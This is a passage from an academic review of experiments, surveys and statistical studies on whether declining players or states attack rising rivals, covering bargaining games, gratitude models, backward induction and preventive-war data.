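Risk aversion could explain why many declining players accept offers that, in theory, they should reject, even if they foresee the second stage perfectly. In the baseline of Abbink and colleagues' game, each player begins the round with 5 tokens. Accepting an offer of 10 guarantees a total of at least 15, while fighting gives an 80% chance of 20 and a 20% chance of nothing. If a player's satisfaction is the square root of its tokens, it will prefer any offer above 7.8 to fighting.

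But Quek's players knew exactly what they would get from fighting. Peace was the risky choice because the rival might change its offer, so dislike of risk should have led to more fighting. Many players without enforcement still chose peace. Quek also measured the players' willingness to take risks and found no significant relationship with their decisions to fight.

Some declining players fought where theory predicts peace. When their chance of winning was 0.7, a quarter of those offered 10 tokens turned them down for a gamble worth 9 on average. Risk aversion also can't explain this, and neither can a concern for fairness, since 10 tokens was half the total.

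Fairness does seem to explain some other choices. In the version where fighting cost 9 tokens, a fight was worth only 7, so declining players should have accepted an offer of 8. Yet they fought about as often as in the baseline when offered fewer than 10 tokens, and only 7.8% of the time when offered 10. They seem to have been willing to give up tokens rather than accept less than half. Abbink and colleagues suggest they may also have wanted to teach rising players a lesson. In later rounds, rising players almost always offered 10, and fighting nearly disappeared.

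A preference for even splits makes people less responsive to the value of fighting. Some accept half the total when they could expect more from a fight, and others reject an offer that is worth more than a fight but less than half. But the preference has limits, since declining players turned down half the total 65.2% of the time when fighting cost only 1 token.

In Quek's game, players could punish a low offer without losing points. With enforcement, most of the fights in the first three rounds followed offers of exactly 3 points, which was what the declining player would get by fighting. A real player has no reason to accept such an offer, although theory usually assumes that an indifferent player will, and refusing it cuts the rival's payoff from 7 points to 3. Rising players seem to have learned to offer a little more, which would help explain why fighting with enforcement became so rare.

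In Tingley's experiment too, players moved closer to the theory with experience, since the overall difference between the two values of δ appeared only in the second set of games. Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 version with students in a game theory class, some before and some after an introductory lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the 95% interval, from −5 to 25 points, includes zero. The lecture used the prisoner's dilemma as its example, so students who had learned only that repetition encourages cooperation should have fought less.

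The overall rate of fighting can stay flat even as players learn, if both sides change their behaviour. In Abbink and colleagues' baseline and the version with a 0.7 chance of winning, combined, the rate of early fighting stayed about the same over the 20 rounds. But controlling for whether the rising player had offered all 10 tokens, the declining player became about 1.6 percentage points more likely to fight with each round. The overall rate didn't grow because rising players were also raising their offers. This suggests that some players needed practice to see what their early advantage was worth, whereas many of Quek's players reacted at once to a simpler problem that was pointed out to them more clearly.

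All four experiments used university students, who may not behave like political leaders. Tingley acknowledged this but saw no reason why a longer future should have the opposite effect on leaders. He thought people with more experience of shifting power might behave more as the theory predicts, and suggested repeating the experiment with military officers. That guess is reasonable, but it assumes that their experience has taught them the right lesson.

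The experiments also involve only small sums. Quek argued that this probably leads them to understate the effect, because people who could lose lives rather than dollars would be more sensitive to the danger of a broken promise. But a real war also puts lives at risk immediately. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, raising the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 9 cut early fighting by more than half, even though the coming loss of power was just as large. Higher stakes could therefore make a declining government more anxious about the future, if they increase the value of what it stands to lose, or more reluctant to fight, if they increase the losses from the war itself.

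## Laboratory tests: does a strong player hold back before roles reverse?

In the experiments on preventive war, a declining player could gain a lasting advantage from one early victory. But in Jiang and colleagues' game, an attack gives the strong player a larger share for only one period, and the balance of power keeps shifting whatever the players do. An early attack can't prevent the decline and may provoke a rival who will soon be stronger, so looking ahead can give a player a reason to hold back but no extra reason to attack.

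In the experiment, 296 students at Shandong University played in fixed pairs for 21 periods. The declining player's strength fell by 0.03 each period, from 0.8 to 0.2, while its rival's rose from 0.2 to 0.8. The students knew this schedule from the start. In each period, both players chose at the same time whether to keep the status quo, which split a pie of tokens equally, or to challenge it. If either challenged, the pie shrank by a tenth and the players shared the rest in proportion to their strengths. Each challenger also paid 1% of the original pie. Strength determined a player's share of the pie, not its chance of winning.

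In peace, each player gets 10,000 tokens, half of the 20,000-token pie. If the declining player challenges in the first period, it gets 0.8 × 0.9 × 20,000 − 200 = 14,200, and its rival gets 3,600. In the eighth period, when its strength is 0.59, it still gets 10,420 by challenging, but in the ninth it gets only 9,880, less than in peace. The rising player gains by challenging in the last eight periods, and neither player gains in the five periods between.

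Standard theory predicts that the declining player will challenge in all of the first eight periods. By backward induction, a selfish rival will challenge later whenever it benefits from doing so, however well it has been treated, so the declining player gains nothing from restraint. The theory predicts conflict in 16 of the 21 periods, or 76.2%.

Both players would do better under a truce. With a constant pie, each would earn 210,000 tokens from unbroken peace and 192,400 from the predicted play. The declining player gains 18,480 from its own eight challenges and loses 36,080 from its rival's.

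### The value of a truce

Jiang and colleagues gave some pairs a constant pie of 20,000 tokens. For others, the pie shrank from 30,000 to 10,000 or grew from 10,000 to 30,000. The standard prediction is the same in all three cases, but the value of a truce differs. The table shows the declining player's possible gains and losses in tokens, and what the students did.

| Pie | Gain from challenging in the first eight periods | Loss if the rival challenges in the last eight | Declining player's challenge rate in the first eight | Conflict over all 21 periods |
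|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 25,620 | 23,220 | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Constant | 18,480 | 36,080 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Growing | 11,340 | 48,940 | 55.0% | 58.4% |

When the pie shrinks, a truce is a bad deal for the declining player even if its rival is certain to keep it. When the pie grows, a truce lets the declining player give up a little while the pie is small to protect a lot when it is large. The students challenged least where a truce was worth most to them, and overall conflict was significantly below the predicted 76.2% only when the pie grew. The difference appeared in the first period, before the students could have learned from playing the game. In that period, 83% of declining players challenged when the pie shrank, 66% when it stayed constant and 56% when it grew.

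These results may not reflect planning, because a player who thought only about the present might have behaved the same way. A challenge in the first period gained 6,300 tokens with the shrinking pie, 4,200 with the constant one and 2,100 with the growing one. If students disliked taking more than half and would do so only for a large enough gain, they would have challenged most with the shrinking pie even without considering the reversal.

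Rising players challenged least at the end of the game with the growing pie, in 75.0% of the last eight periods, compared with 89.5% with the constant pie and 86.2% with the shrinking one. Jiang and colleagues argue that this rules out larger stakes as the cause of more challenges, since rising players should then have challenged most at the end of the growing-pie game. But their rivals had also treated them better earlier in that game, which may have offset the greater temptation to challenge.

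Another comparison holds the present stakes fixed. The declining player in the first eight periods with a growing pie faced the same combinations of strength and pie size, in reverse order, as the rising player in the last eight periods with a shrinking pie. The early players challenged 55.0% of the time and the late ones 86.2%. When the early players had a shrinking pie and the late players a growing one, the rates were almost the same (77.9% and 75.0%). Early players thus held back more than their late counterparts when a truce was worth having, but not when it was worthless. This is the experiment's best evidence of planning, although the late players had also already played earlier periods, besides having fewer left.

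### What the late players remembered

With a constant pie, the strong player challenged in 67.8% of the first eight periods, and the new strong player challenged in 89.5% of the last eight. Both groups had the same strengths and stakes, but only the early players faced a reversal. The gap of about 22 percentage points may not be due to foresight alone, because by the time the late players became strong, they had played at least 13 periods with the same person, who had usually challenged them.

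Early hostility tended to last. Conflict occurred in an average of 37.7% of the remaining periods when the first period was peaceful, and 78.0% when it was not. Part of this difference arises because some people are more aggressive than others, and a declining player who challenged once tended to do so again.

The rising player's behaviour is better evidence that players react to a rival's earlier choice. The computer paired the students at random, and the declining player made its first choice before seeing its rival act, so it could not have been responding to the rival's character. Rising players challenged about 34 percentage points more often in the last eight periods if their rival had challenged in the first period. A purely selfish player would have ignored that earlier challenge.

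For the constant pie, the regression estimates in the same study imply that rising players challenged in roughly 98% of the last eight periods after a hostile start and 72% after a peaceful one. The 72% is close to the early players' 67.8%, so retaliation seems to account for most of the gap between early and late players. The reversal may still have mattered, because late players in peaceful pairs had reason to be grateful and early players did not.

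We can also use these reactions to estimate whether restraint was profitable. With a constant pie, holding back for eight periods costs 18,480 tokens, and complete peace in the last eight saves 36,080. Restraint is therefore profitable only if it lowers the rival's later challenge rate by more than 51 percentage points, or 23 points with a growing pie. A reduction of 34 points would make restraint profitable with the growing pie but not with the constant one. The estimate is rough because it treats the response to one peaceful period as the response to eight and spreads the later challenges evenly. It suggests that a selfish student who foresaw everything could reasonably have challenged with a constant pie, and so that not every early challenge was short-sighted.

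### A model of gratitude

To explain their results, Jiang and colleagues add a psychological cost to the standard model. The cost, g, is measured in tokens and applies each time a rising player challenges a rival that has never challenged it. An unchallenged rising player therefore refrains from challenging only while g is larger than what it could gain by doing so.

With a constant pie, that gain rises from 420 tokens in period 14 to 4,200 in period 21. A rising player with g = 2,600 would hold back through period 18 and challenge in the last three periods. By then, its restraint would have saved the declining player 18,500 tokens, slightly more than the 18,480 the declining player would gain by challenging early. So a selfish declining player should hold back if it thinks g is above 2,580. With a growing pie, it should hold back if it thinks g is above 1,875, because restraint means giving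 up less at first. With a shrinking pie, no value of g makes restraint worthwhile.

As in Kreps and colleagues' work on the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player can benefit from cooperating if its partner might not be entirely selfish. In this model, the rising player's reluctance to challenge comes from how its rival has behaved, so it doesn't depend on any future interaction.

Under the model, every declining player should challenge at once when the pie is shrinking, but about one in six did not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that declining players may also dislike starting a conflict. That is plausible, but it weakens the case for planning, because players with this dislike would hold back more when the present gain is smaller, even if they never looked ahead. Jiang and colleagues also devised the model after seeing the results, so its fit is not an independent test.

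Answers to a questionnaire give the model some support. After the game, students rated from 0 to 10 how much they assumed other people had good intentions. Each extra point was associated with the declining player being about 4 percentage points less likely to challenge in the first period. Trusting players may have expected their rivals to return their restraint, or they may just have been kinder. The game may also have affected the ratings, since a student whose rival had just spent eight periods challenging might well have reported less trust.

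### What Americans expected of China and the United States

Jiang and colleagues followed the experiment with a survey of 813 Americans in January 2025. Respondents read that China was catching up with the United States and might overtake it. They then estimated the chance that tensions would escalate into conflict within ten years under two economic scenarios. The average estimate was 31.6% if the world economy grew and 44.5% if it declined. The gap was about the same whichever scenario came first.

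The survey result agrees with the experiment on the effect of economic prospects. But China's rise was the same in both scenarios, so the survey doesn't show whether people respond to a shift in power. It also asked respondents to predict what countries would do, not to plan for a country's decline.

Two other questions were more directly about the choice between attack and restraint. In one, 57.6% agreed that if "we" are friendly first, others will respond with peace even after becoming stronger. In the other, about 71% disapproved of the United States striking China while the United States still had an advantage. The survey used the term "preemptive strike", but this fits the definition of a preventive attack.

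Among people who were pessimistic about the world economy, 7.3% supported a strike, compared with 16.3% of optimists, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Politics may partly explain this, since conservative respondents were more optimistic about the economy and less confident that others would repay friendliness. In any case, expecting a conflict in hard times did not make people more willing to support a strike.

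### When control changes hands by lot or by vote

In repeated bargaining, players can also lose control without any change in strength. In *Persistence of power*, Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) had 105 students divide 200 tokens in groups of three. One member, the agenda setter, proposed a division, which needed one other vote to pass. After each agreement there was a 70% chance of another round. In one version, the computer chose a new agenda setter at random for each round. In the other, the agenda setter kept the position if a majority voted to let them.

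If players ignore what happened in earlier rounds, the agenda setter should keep 147 tokens, give 53 to one ally and give the third player nothing. The students shared far more widely, especially when they could not keep the agenda-setting role. With random selection, 72.1% of the proposals that passed at the first attempt gave a significant share to all three players, compared with 41.8% when the agenda setter could stay in office. The difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.088).

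When agenda setters could keep their position, the same person held it for all of the first four rounds in 91.7% of cases. They often did this by giving one ally the same share each time, so they had little need to be generous to the third player. As in the chain of civilisations, those who expected to stay strong had less reason to treat weaker players well.

The students also had good reason to expect repayment when control did change hands. With random selection, among players who had received nothing and then gained control and chose only one ally, 83.3% left out the previous agenda setter. Former allies included the previous agenda setter 81.8% of the time. Some students stated the bargain openly in the chat before each proposal. One wrote, "lets do half half will do the same with you".

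But sharing in this game doesn't increase the total, whereas a truce in Jiang and colleagues' game prevents waste. Random selection gives each player the same chance of every position, so equal sharing and the 147–53–0 division both yield an expected 66.7 tokens per round. A selfish player who doesn't mind risk therefore gains nothing by switching from one to the other. The students may have wanted a steadier income or feared exclusion, but many also argued that equal shares were fair.

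Comparison with one-off bargaining gives some reason to think that players took the future into account. Agranov and colleagues report that in earlier one-off experiments, between 65% and 90% of divisions benefited only the smallest group that could pass them. In the repeated game with randomly selected agenda setters, 27.9% did, even though the agenda setter's immediate power is the same in both games. But repetition also lets groups develop habits and punish past conduct, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expecting to lose control.

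*A Simple Twist of Fate* is an experiment that tests the effect of losing power separately from the effect of being judged on how one used it. A policymaker decided how to share a public good. In some groups the policymaker was never replaced, and in others a random replacement always took over. In two further versions, members could vote the policymaker out, and both led to more equal sharing. A policymaker who will lose office anyway has less to gain from pleasing voters than one who can keep it.

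Present threats can also produce concessions. In *When Do Conflicting Parties Share Political Power?* (Battaglini and Mechtenberg, 2015), a privileged group chose the voting rule for an election. The group gave up little of its advantage voluntarily and somewhat more when the other group could punish it.

People can also be slow to adjust to a shift they can see. In *Competing for Influence in Networks through Strategic Targeting*, Comola, Rusinowska and Villeval (2024) had 423 participants compete with a computer to influence a small network. The computer's influence rose or fell in known steps between one and five times the participant's. Participants chose a best response 70% of the time when it was rising and 69% when it was falling. When the computer had twice their influence, the rates were 56% in the rising sequence and 68% in the falling one, and when it had five times their influence,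 they were 75% and 56%. Comola and colleagues think these differences arose because participants had to change targets at different points in the two sequences. Participants' choices did not affect later periods, so the experiment tests adjustment to present power rather than restraint.

### Gifts before a known reversal

One way to isolate foresight is to tell some players about a reversal and surprise others with it. Stanca, Bruni and Corazzini (2007) used this design with 96 people in *Testing Theories of Reciprocity*. One player in each pair could give away up to 20 tokens, and the experimenters tripled the gift. The roles then reversed. Half of the pairs knew this in advance, and the others learned of it only after the first gift.

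A first player who doesn't know about the reversal can't be giving to get something back, so if first players give more when they know, the extra giving is evidence of planning. Stanca and colleagues focused on the second players, who matched the first gift more closely when it could not have been strategic. Foresight may therefore reduce the reward for restraint, because a rival who knows the strong player expects a reversal may see its kindness as calculated. This would make g smaller in the model of Jiang and colleagues.

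Other experiments suggest that people give with the future in mind. *You always meet twice* used a similar contrast between a known and a surprise second meeting in a trust game, and found that subjects expected others to be kind for strategic reasons. In the game in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014), two players consider a proposal with random payoffs in each period. The payoffs always add up to a gain, but one player may lose, and either can veto the proposal. Players sometimes accepted a loss, and Cabral and colleagues found that selfish concern for future favours explained this better than altruism or gratitude. Neither experiment has one player steadily losing power to the other, but both suggest that the basic motive for restraint exists.

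### How to isolate foresight

Jiang and colleagues' game needs a version without a reversal. All of their pairs faced the same reversal because the experiment was designed to test the effect of economic prospects, according to its registration as *War and Peace in the Shadow of the Future*. A researcher could start every strong player at 0.8 with a pie of 20,000 tokens, then tell half of the pairs that their strengths would reverse and the other half that they would stay the same. If the strong players who expected a reversal showed more restraint in their first choice, that would meet the earlier test for planning, and shared history could not explain the difference.

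If the two groups behaved alike, however, the result would be hard to interpret, because players might have foreseen the reversal and concluded that a selfish rival would challenge them whatever they did. An experiment could rule this out by replacing the rival with a computer and telling players that it will challenge in the last eight periods only if they have challenged before. A selfish player who looks ahead should then give up 18,480 tokens to save 36,080, while one who looks only at the present should challenge at once. Fairness towards the rival would matter much less, since nobody would receive the computer's tokens. Delaying the reversal while keeping these gains and losses the same would show how far ahead players look.

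## How people reason about a coming power shift

A player might reject an offer because they foresee losing power or only because they resent the offer, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. To find out, some researchers have asked people to explain their decisions, and others have recorded what people looked at before deciding.

### What survey respondents chose

Tingley (2017), in *Rising Power on the Mind*, asked 1,372 Americans about a fictional island that the United States shares with another country. The other country will probably grow stronger and now proposes to take over a small part of the American territory. Respondents could accept the proposal, or reject it and start a conflict. Some read that the other country would become slightly more powerful, and others read that it would become much more powerful. Tingley also told some respondents that both countries would publicly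 agree to the proposal.

Without a public agreement, respondents were significantly more likely to reject the proposal if they expected the large shift. This comparison comes closer to the test for planning than the bargaining experiments did, because only the expected future differs. Each person answered once, so nobody could have learned from earlier rounds. But respondents read that a shift was coming and how large it would be, and they faced no penalty for a careless answer. A country that will become "much more" powerful may also seem more threatening today.

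The size of the shift made no detectable difference when the two countries were going to make a public agreement. In the bargaining models, such an agreement should change nothing, because nobody can enforce it. Abbink and colleagues' students, who ignored promises that weren't binding, behaved more like the models. Tingley's respondents may have thought that a government would damage its reputation by breaking its word in public, or they may just have expected people to keep promises. The first explanation is compatible with careful planning, but Tingley couldn't tell the two apart.

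### What they wrote

After choosing, each respondent wrote a couple of sentences explaining their choice. Tingley analysed these explanations with a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each answer belongs to each group. He then read typical answers and named each group.

The most common theme was that the United States should act before it lost its lead. One respondent wrote, "The US should take control of the island while we are stronger". Others argued that the rival would later try to take more, or that giving way would make the United States look weak to other countries. But many people raised other issues, such as the deaths and expense a war would bring, or the possibility of negotiating or selling the island.

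Tingley concludes that a plurality of respondents focused on the power shift and the commitment problem it creates. The method measures shares of text, so it doesn't show how many people did this. "Plurality" may also overstate how many saw that the rival couldn't bind itself, because someone can want to act from strength without having thought about promises. The most distinctive words in the theme Tingley called "Avoid Future Exploitation" include "demand", "weak" and a shortened form of "precedent". Fear of setting a precedent makes sense even against a rival whose strength never changes, as in Pei's model.

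Respondents who expected the large shift wrote more about acting now and about later exploitation, and less about costs and negotiation. When the shift was large, a public agreement made the first two themes less common. These changes were at most a few percentage points of the text, so the size of the shift probably changed the reasoning of only a minority. Respondents explained their choices after making them, so some may have been justifying decisions they had reached for other reasons.

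### Would they exploit a power shift themselves?

To test the models' assumption that a rising side will use its new strength, Tingley asked another 1,388 Americans to imagine their own country in that position. In this version, the United States was the weaker side when it divided a strategic territory with another country, and it has since become slightly or much stronger. The question was whether it should now demand more land.

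Support for taking more land was higher after a large gain in power than after a small one, and highest when the two countries had never publicly agreed to the division. But most respondents didn't want to take more, even though the text said that many Americans were unhappy with the division. When Tingley left that sentence out in a separate test, support for taking more land disappeared. Some respondents explained that being stronger didn't make it right to take more, and others said that the country should honour its agreements.

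Respondents seemed more inclined to fear another country's growing power than to use their own country's. If leaders think the same way, some declining states may fear demands that the rising state would never make. But the two versions aren't exactly parallel, because one is about giving up land and the other about taking it, and people usually mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

Survey respondents also give up nothing by favoring restraint. In Quek's game, where the players had something to gain, rising players who could reduce their offers nearly always did. People may sincerely disapprove of exploiting a weaker side and still do it when they stand to benefit.

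### Emotional arousal

Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, found evidence that fear makes a declining side less likely to attack, contrary to what one might expect. In two laboratory experiments, they studied how people reacted to changes in bargaining power and measured participants' emotional arousal by their skin conductance, which increases when arousal makes them sweat slightly.

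Renshon and colleagues found that people rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become more powerful, as the theory predicts, but that arousal interfered with this response. They conclude that arousal disrupts people's ability to think ahead and reason backwards when they face a large power shift, which makes them less prone to commitment problems. Their second experiment imitated institutions that can solve a commitment problem, and the results supported the idea that such institutions also work on individuals.

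These results are mixed evidence for the idea that preventive attack is purely a matter of calculation. Aroused people rejected fewer offers, whereas they should have rejected more if rejection were only an outburst of anger. That suggests that some of the calmer participants were thinking ahead. But in the models, two players with the same odds, payoffs and discount factor should make the same choice however they feel. The models leave out something that affects people most when a shift is large, which is also when a declining side has the strongest reason to fight.

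*The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* (Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, 2017) relates the finding to the distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People under stress may rely more on the fast kind. In Jiang and colleagues' game, a strong player who stopped thinking ahead would notice only the immediate gain from a challenge. Arousal could therefore reduce early attacks in a game like Fearon's but increase them in a game where restraint is rewarded later.

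It's less certain that arousal is the cause. Some people may have become aroused because the problem confused them, and they might have reasoned badly about it anyway.

### What bargainers look at

To solve a game backwards, a player has to know what is at stake at the end. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) used this to observe planning more directly. Pairs of people bargained over a sum of money for up to three rounds. The first player made an offer, and if the second refused it, the sum shrank and the second player made the next offer. The computer hid each round's sum but let players look at the sums one at a time, as often as they liked, and recorded which ones they looked at.

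Suppose the three sums are $5, $2.50 and $1.25. If the players reach the last round, the first player can keep the whole $1.25, because a refusal would leave the second player with nothing. In the second round, the second player therefore has to offer $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. So the first player should offer $1.25 at the start, and a selfish second player will accept.

A selfish player who looks only one round ahead makes a different offer, $2.50, because the second player could claim that whole sum in the next round. This is half of the original $5, so an offer that looks fair can come from short foresight. We can't tell from the offers alone whether a player was being fair or short-sighted, but a player who never looks at the last sum can't have used it to reason backwards.

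On average, people offered each other $2.11. Crawford (2015) reports in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions* that about 10% never looked at the last sum, and many looked at the sums in an order that doesn't fit backward induction. The less their searches fit backward induction, the further their decisions tended to be from the theoretical solution. Crawford also describes evidence that some players treated the first round as the whole game, some looked one round ahead and some looked two.

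In another version, people played against a computer that they knew would follow the selfish solution. Average offers fell only to $1.84, although nobody needed to be fair to the computer or worry about offending it. After the experimenters taught people backward induction, the average fell to $1.22. They had been able to do the reasoning, but most of them needed someone to suggest it.

These averages also help separate fairness from poor calculation. Replacing the human opponent removed 27 cents of the 86-cent gap between $2.11 and the predicted $1.25, and instruction removed the other 59 cents. In his slides, Crawford attributes the gap about equally to calculation and to the wish to punish unfair offers. Johnson and colleagues attribute most of it to limited calculation, and their figures support this.

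Players who have learned to plan may still have good reason not to follow the theory, because a low offer is a poor choice if the other player doesn't understand why they should accept it. Johnson and colleagues found that when trained people bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

An experiment by Binmore and colleagues tested another assumption behind backward induction, that a player treats the value of a later stage like an equal sum of money. Crawford (2001) reports in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* that people responded less to changes in the expected value of a later stage than to equal changes in final payoffs. They also made less aggressive proposals in the second stage of a game than in an equivalent one-stage game. A declining side faces much the same difficulty, because a coming power shift changes what later bargaining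 will be worth but not today's payoffs.

### How many steps people plan

In these bargaining games, players also had to predict what someone else would do. Bone, Hey and Suckling largely removed that difficulty in *Do people plan?* (2009) by having the same person make both the present and the future decision. They chose payoffs that made one first move better for anyone who foresaw their own second move and preferred more money to less, so attitudes to risk couldn't explain a wrong choice.

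Over half of the participants didn't appear to plan ahead, and the result was similar when a different person made the second decision. Experience didn't help, except possibly when the experimenters made people commit to the second move in advance. This is discouraging for the idea that people will learn to foresee a power shift, since these participants had to look only one decision ahead and knew who would make it.

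Larger prizes might make people think harder. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. In one part of the show, three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked from 5 to 100 cents in steps of five. Each can spin once or twice, and the highest total that doesn't exceed 100 cents wins.

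The game tests foresight because the first contestant's best choice depends on how many rivals they consider. Leaving aside bonus prizes, a contestant with one rival still to play should stop after a first spin of 55 or more. With two rivals still to play, the threshold rises to 70, because at least one of them will probably beat a total of 60. A first contestant who stops at 55, 60 or 65 is therefore playing as if there were no third contestant.

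Contestants systematically deviated from the best strategy. Klein Teeselink and colleagues found that limited foresight explained these deviations well. Many contestants apparently tried to beat only the next person. Choices improved over the decades, perhaps because later contestants had watched earlier ones.

People seem to do better when the link between their present choice and the future is simple. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which pairs of people repeatedly chose among seven levels of effort. Both earned the most if both chose the highest level, but high effort was wasted if the partner chose low effort. When people had a new partner each time, their efforts stayed widely scattered, with no clear trend. When the same pairs played together for seven periods, 12 of 14 reached the highest level, often after starting much lower.

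Many people with fixed partners evidently made a high effort early to encourage their partner to do the same. They accepted a loss now for a gain later, as a strong player does when it holds back before power shifts to its opponent. The effort game is an easier case, because both players want the same outcome and neither is about to become stronger than the other.

Skilled board game players can look much further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted people's moves with a model that searches through possible continuations, then used it to estimate how deeply each person planned. More expert players planned more deeply, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. The model also predicted response times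 and eye movements, which makes it more likely that the model captures how people were thinking as well as which moves they made.

This shows that foresight can improve with practice, but players of a board game know all the rules and can play again as soon as they lose, so it is less clear how much of the skill carries over to politics. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that highly experienced elites are more likely than other people to bargain with strategic skill, but also more prone to overconfidence. An overconfident leader might reason correctly from a bad estimate of the odds and go to war as a result.

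### Does power make people more patient?

Planning for decline also requires caring about what happens later. In *Power and Reduced Temporal Discounting* (2013), Joshi and Fast argued that having power makes people care more about the future. They found that people in high-power roles were less likely than people in low-power roles to prefer a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one. Prompting people to feel powerful had a similar effect, which Joshi and Fast attributed to people feeling more connected to their future selves when they feel powerful. People who felt powerful at work had also saved more money over their lives.

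People who plan carefully may be more likely both to save and to reach powerful positions, which could explain the savings result. The experiments avoid that problem, but attempts to replicate them have had inconsistent results. Briefly feeling powerful in a laboratory is also very different from spending years in office. The effect is still too uncertain to support a prediction about how governments behave.

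If the effect is real, it could make a strong but declining agent more likely to attack, as in Powell's model. It could also help evenly matched parties keep a truce, as in de Figueiredo's model.

There is some evidence that patience affects how people think about war. In an experiment by Joshua Kertzer that Hafner-Burton and colleagues summarise, more patient people were less sensitive to casualties in a hypothetical military intervention, perhaps because they gave more weight to its long-term effects. A government considering a preventive attack also has to weigh immediate deaths against a later benefit, although the intervention in the experiment didn't involve a declining power.

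Impatience is a poor explanation for why the bargainers in Johnson and colleagues' experiment didn't look ahead, because they could have reached the last round within minutes.

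## States facing rising rivals: statistics and archives

The bargainers in these experiments could read the future stakes on a screen, but a government has to forecast its rival's power, and researchers have to find out what it forecast. Some political scientists compare many pairs of states to see whether expected decline makes war more likely. Others read what leaders told each other before they decided.

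### The statistical evidence

Lemke (2003) carried out the first general statistical test in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, counted how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present but had no consistent effect.

These findings are compatible. Suppose 200 states see a rival gaining on them, and 20 go to war. If 15 of those 20 had a preventive motive, a historian who studies only wars will find it in three-quarters of them and may conclude that it is a major cause. But if 135 of the 180 states that stayed at peace also had it, the proportion is the same in both groups, and the motive doesn't help predict which states will fight.

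Unlike Lemke, *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. Fearon's and Powell's models predict this pattern, in which the state that is losing relative power attacks first.

The 2015 study used a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, because the changes that happened are a poor guide to what leaders expected. Leaders may have failed to foresee a change, or they may have foreseen one and prevented it. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. A researcher who found no sign afterward of the jump in Iraqi power that Israel feared might have concluded that Israel had no preventive motive.

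A statistical forecast avoids this problem, but it is the researcher's forecast, not the leader's. Levy points out in *Preventive War* that the usual data on armies, economies and populations miss many of the changes that have alarmed governments. Japan worried in 1904 about the completion of Russia's Trans-Siberian Railway, and Israel worried in 1955 about a Czech arms sale to Egypt. Governments facing the same rival can also fear different things. In the mid-1930s, France most feared the German army, while Britain most feared the German air force.

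Errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so Lemke's result is only weak evidence that the motive doesn't matter. The positive result also has a weakness, since a state that is expected to grow may already be making more demands on its neighbours, who might attack it over those demands.

Uncertainty about future power may also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines a state that has suddenly gained an advantage and may soon lose it. Suppose its chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.7, and fighting costs the two sides a combined 0.15 per period. If the state is very patient and sure that the whole gain will disappear next period, it expects to lose 0.2, which is more than the cost of fighting, so it attacks. If it thinks half the gain will last, it expects to lose only 0.1, and Powell's condition for war no longer holds. *Peaceful Uncertainty* concludes that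 models in which states know the coming shift predict too much war, and its tests on power shifts and wars between states support this.

### Does a nearly equal rival pose the greatest danger?

Schub argues in *Unfair Fights* that a declining state is more likely to attack a rising rival that is still much weaker, although many people associate the danger of war with the moment when the rival catches up. In Fearon's model, the size of the shift needed to cause a war doesn't depend on who is stronger at the start. Schub also assumes that fighting a weak state causes smaller losses than fighting a strong one. For very patient states, a shift of 0.05 is too small to cause war if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be 0.10, but large enough if they would be 0.02. The outcome of a war between equals is also the hardest to predict, which gives cautious leaders another reason to avoid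 one.

Schub estimated how the initial balance of power affects the probability of preventive conflict, using 113 cases in which a state had a rival with a nuclear programme and 16 in which a major power's capabilities shifted. He measured the initial balance by military spending. He estimates that the baseline probability of preventive conflict is 16%, and that moving from a nearly equal pair, such as Egypt and Iraq, to a very unequal one, such as the United States and Iraq, raises the probability by 21 percentage points.

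This comparison varies present power rather than the expected future, so it doesn't meet the earlier test for planning. A strong state may attack a weak one simply because it can. Schub also notes that the shifts were not randomly assigned. A weak state that fears an attack may never start a nuclear programme, and such states do not appear in his sample.

Schub's result conflicts with the best-known claim about rising powers. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He counts 12 that ended in war and four that did not, including the Cold War and the United States' replacement of Britain as the leading power.

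With so few cases, the rate of war depends heavily on what counts as a case. If Allison missed eight peaceful transitions, the rate would fall from 75% to 50%, and peaceful transitions are easy to miss because no war draws attention to them. The count also doesn't show that the declining side attacked, or that it attacked because it was declining. Allison treats Japan as the rising power in its conflict with the United States, yet in 1941 Japan's leaders thought their country was losing ground.

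Kim and Morrow gave a theoretical reason to doubt that catching up is especially dangerous. If everyone can see a state growing, its rivals should grant its demands bit by bit, so that no large grievance builds up. Passing from 90% to 110% of the leader's strength should then matter no more than any other step of the same size. This argument works best for slow shifts, which economic growth usually produces, whereas a nuclear weapon can change the balance almost at once. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare, which supports Powell's doubt that growth alone can explain many wars.

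### Patience and motives

A government's patience is also hard to measure. In *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009) studied how the shadow of the future relates to whether states bargain at all. Such studies need an observable proxy for patience, and the obvious proxies also measure other things. For example, leaders who expect a long time in office may be more patient, but they may also face weaker opposition to a war.

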